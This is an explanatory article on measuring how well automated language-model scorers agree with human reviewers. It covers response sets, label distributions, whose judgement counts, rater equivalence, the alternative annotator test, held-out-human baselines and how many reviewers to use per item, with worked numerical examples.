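| Only approval is reasonable | 60 | 30 |
| Only rejection is reasonable | 40 | 10 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 60 |
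| Approve when forced to choose | 60 | 60 |
| Reject when forced to choose | 40 | 40 |

Outputs A and B receive identical votes, but 60 reviewers find approval reasonable for output A and 90 do for output B. More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference, because they don't show how many reviewers who chose "reject" would also have accepted "approve". None would have for output A, and 75% would have for output B.

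### How forced choices can select the wrong scorer

Forced choices are especially misleading when people and scorers resolve doubtful cases differently. Suppose reviewers find only approval reasonable for 60 outputs, only rejection reasonable for 20, and both reasonable for another 20, which they approve when forced to choose. A cautious scorer that agrees with the reviewers about which labels are reasonable, but rejects whenever both are, matches 80 of the 100 forced labels. A permissive scorer that approves the same 80 outputs as the reviewers, but also treats approval as reasonable for ten of the 20 they would only reject and approves those too, matches 90.

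A team relying on forced labels would pick the permissive scorer. But if the scorers return response sets and the product should block only outputs that can't reasonably be approved, the cautious scorer makes the right decision on all 100 outputs. The permissive one lets through ten that should be blocked.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using nine commercial language models as scorers on 11 rating tasks for properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each of several agreement measures, they picked the scorer that agreed best with people, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Scorers selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

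The 31% is a worst case, not an estimate of what a typical team would lose, and it depends on an assumption about people. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to construct human response sets. To do this, they varied the chance that someone who chose a negative label also found the positive one reasonable, staying within the range they had measured across language models. That range was wide, from 10% to 53% for the fluency of news summaries. They also used the same chance for every item in a task, although reviewers are presumably more torn about some outputs than others.

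Choosing scorers by kappa or by agreement with the majority label gave poor results even when few people found both labels reasonable. A measure that compared the full distribution of forced labels did nearly as well as response sets until the chance that a reviewer found both labels reasonable reached about 20% to 30%. Above that range, a small number of response sets could recover much of the loss. With forced labels and response sets for only 100 items, the researchers could estimate how reviewers chose one label from their response sets, and the scorers selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete data.

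Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation takes even less effort: tell reviewers what to do when both labels seem reasonable. The form could include a clearly defined "maybe", or the rubric could require rejection in such cases. Response sets are the fallback when a team can't fully specify the task, since choosing every reasonable label may take reviewers more effort than choosing one.

### Keeping the distribution of labels

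A team can also keep the share of reviewers who chose each label. If 60% of reviewers approve an output and a scorer predicts that 90% would, a comparison with the majority label counts this as a perfect match. Total variation, which adds the differences between the predicted and actual shares, gives 0.3 for approvals plus 0.3 for rejections, or 0.6.

A label share of 0.6 doesn't mean that the output has a 60% chance of being truly acceptable, as a Dawid–Skene probability of 0.6 would. Estimating a share takes many votes. With five reviewers, the standard error of a 60% approval rate is 22 percentage points, and with 20 it is still 11. If reviewers were forced to choose, the shares can't distinguish output A from output B.

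### Whose judgement counts?

An overall approval rate can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 80% of a panel's 70 younger reviewers approve the joke about Maria, but only 20% of its 30 older reviewers do. The panel approves it by 62 votes to 38. A scorer that approves the joke agrees with 80% of the younger reviewers but only 20% of the older ones, so the team should report the scorer's agreement with each group separately.

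Some datasets make such comparisons possible. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes D3code, which contains judgements of offensive text by 4,309 people from 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. In DICES, 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations.

If the panel had 30 younger and 70 older reviewers with the same opinions, it would reject the joke by 62 votes to 38. The team decides whose judgement counts when it recruits the panel, even if nobody discusses it. Making that choice openly and recording the reason would be better. For example, a team might let pharmacists settle questions about doses and give older workers the final say on whether a joke demeans them.

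### A deployed scorer must still decide

A product can't show 60% of an answer, so someone has to turn the distribution of reviewers' labels into a verdict, and a majority vote seems a fair way to do it. A theorem in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives this approach some support. If the aim is to agree with as many individual reviewers as possible, the best scorer always predicts the majority vote.

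A majority vote also sets the bar for approval at half of the reviewers. A team might approve an output only if at least 80% of reviewers find approval reasonable, which would block output A and pass output B. It could also set a higher bar for medical advice than for speeches. These choices require the response sets, so a team that keeps only the majority labels can't change the bar later without collecting new responses.

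Another option is to keep human review for contested items, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. This could be expensive, because up to half of the items in one of their datasets were contested. It is also difficult, because no panel has voted on a new output, so the scorer would have to predict whether people will dispute it.

The objection is right that someone must eventually choose a rule for disputed outputs, and no measure of agreement can determine which one. That is a reason to choose the rule deliberately, but it doesn't justify discarding the votes.

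### Is human agreement the most a scorer can achieve?

A scorer can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other, although developers sometimes treat agreement between reviewers as an upper limit. Suppose that, 85% of the time, each reviewer independently gives the label most reviewers would give. Two reviewers then agree on 74.5% of outputs, but a scorer that always predicts the majority label agrees with each of them 85% of the time. The scorer's agreement is higher because it doesn't have individual reviewers' quirks, but it may still share the majority's errors.

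Resnick and colleagues' rater equivalence turns this comparison into a number of people. A developer sets one reviewer aside and measures how well the combined labels of one, two, three or more others predict that reviewer's label. The scorer's rater equivalence is the size of the panel that predicts as well as the scorer does. With the reviewers above, majority votes would give these results:

| Panel | Match with another reviewer's label |
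|---|---|
| One reviewer | 74.5% |
| Three reviewers | 80.7% |
| Five reviewers | 83.1% |
| Unlimited reviewers | 85.0% |

A scorer that matches individual reviewers 81% of the time is therefore worth about three of them. This comparison is easier to interpret than the 81% alone, because 81% would be excellent on this task but poor on one where reviewers nearly always agree.

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test asks a narrower question, which is whether a team can justify using a scorer in place of a human labeller. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

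1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, check whether the scorer or that person agrees more with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the scorer's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work.
4. Repeat for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The scorer passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

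The suggested allowance is larger for people who cost more to hire. It is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 items the scorer agrees more with the others on 12, the person does on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the scorer's share is 82% and the person's is 88%. With the allowance for experts, the scorer has to beat 68%, and it does so by a statistically significant margin. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it has to beat 78%, and 100 items are too few to show that it does. The same scorer could therefore be good enough to replace an expert but not a crowdworker. A scorer that passes the test is good value, but not necessarily as good as a person.

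In the researchers' experiments with models available in early 2025, at least one model passed on eight of ten datasets. Nearly every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

The test can also reward a scorer for often giving the most common label when labels are skewed. On a set of news summaries, the small model Mistral had the highest average share of wins and ties, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. People had given the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight.

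A team with one trusted expert can use a variant of the test that treats the expert's labels as correct and measures whether the scorer matches them better than non-experts do. The team is then explicitly choosing whose judgement counts, and the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the expert's labels.

### A fair human baseline

He and colleagues examined comparisons between scorers and people on three software tasks:

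| Task | Items | People rating each item |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 |
| Commit messages, in which programmers describe a change to code | 400 | 6 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 |

Studies of automated quality scorers usually combine people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measure the scorer's agreement with it. They compare this figure with the agreement between individual people. This comparison makes the scorer look better than it is, because the median smooths out individual quirks and is therefore a steadier target than another person's ratings.

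To remedy this, the researchers give people the same kind of target. They compare each person's ratings with the median of everyone else's, then calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all these comparisons to get the held-out-human baseline.

| Ratings compared | Scorer with the median | People with each other | Held-out human with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well commit messages explain the reason for a change, contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
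| Readability of code, all items | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On contested commit messages, GPT-4's apparent lead over people shrank from 0.24 (before rounding) to 0.06, which was no longer statistically significant. On readability, Mistral Large went from slightly ahead of people to behind, though that gap could also be due to chance. Across all items on each task, the scorers the original studies reported as best scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the held-out-human baseline in all nine comparisons.

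GPT-4-turbo kept one large lead: it was 0.43 ahead of the baseline at judging whether contested code summaries covered the code adequately. But choosing items because people disagreed about them automatically lowers those people's agreement. For example, if a team uses approve-or-reject labels and selects outputs on which two reviewers disagreed, the reviewers' agreement on those outputs is 0%. Any third rater must match one of the two on every output, so even a coin toss would agree with them half the time on average.

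He and colleagues checked for this effect by treating one of the three raters as the automated scorer and counting a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries, against the same two raters, was 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Since an ordinary person gets a larger lead this way, GPT-4-turbo's lead is no evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

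Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were also significantly below the baseline on every task overall. They used the original studies' prompts and might have done better with prompts written for them. A system in which several AI agents negotiate a score had a higher alpha than humans on readability (0.52 against 0.40), and the difference was statistically significant in one of the researchers' checks. But people rarely agreed about readability, so closeness to their median is weak evidence of good judgement.

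For comparisons that need a single number, the researchers propose a measure on which 0 is random scoring and 1 is human agreement. Items count for more when people agree on them. On a five-point scale where all marks are equally common, three ratings of 5 give an item a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give it 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give it zero. This is a sensible way to rank scorers on clear cases, but it largely ignores disputed ones. Disputed items made up half of the commit messages in the comparison above but received only 17% of the weight.

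### More outputs or more reviewers?

Human baselines and label distributions both require several labels per output, so a team with a fixed budget has to label fewer outputs. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted their simulator to real datasets, then generated human labels and the responses of two models. One model drew its responses from the same distribution as the people, and the other had noise mixed in. They looked for the smallest number of human labels that would show a statistically significant difference between the models.

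| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing label distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items, 1 reviewer each | About 8 items, 120 reviewers each |
| DICES | 1,000 items, 1 reviewer each | About 6 items, 80 reviewers each |
| D3code | 1,250 items, 2 reviewers each | About 7 items, 140 reviewers each |

The best design depended mainly on the measure. With majority votes, extra reviewers on the same item helped both models choose the most common label, which let the worse model catch up. With distributions (measured by total variation), extra reviewers showed more precisely how opinion was divided.

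Korn and Welty conclude from this work that the usual three to five reviewers per item are often too few, and that teams often need more than ten. That seems right for label distributions but too broad for approve-or-reject verdicts, where one or two reviewers per item usually worked best. Even for distributions, the recommendation depends on the statistical method. In the same simulations, the confidence intervals for total variation on these three datasets were narrowest with five to seven reviewers per item.

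Six or eight outputs are also too few to test a product. The simulated noise affected every item, so a handful was enough to detect it. But a real chatbot might fail only on questions about drug doses, and a small sample could easily include no such questions. The researchers also haven't collected new labels to test their recommendations, which they say was beyond their budget.

The simulations assumed that labels on different items were unrelated. In practice, one harsh reviewer may label dozens of outputs, and those labels provide less evidence than the same number from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels and keeping track of who gave them. In the toxic-comments dataset, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, the number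 of labels needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 to 2,500.

The follow-up also weakens the case for using one reviewer per item to compare majority votes. One reviewer was still best for the toxic comments, but 40 per item was best on DICES and 100 on D3code. A team with only one label per output also can't calculate a held-out-human baseline. A reasonable compromise is to give most outputs one label and have a panel large enough to show how opinion divides label a random subset.
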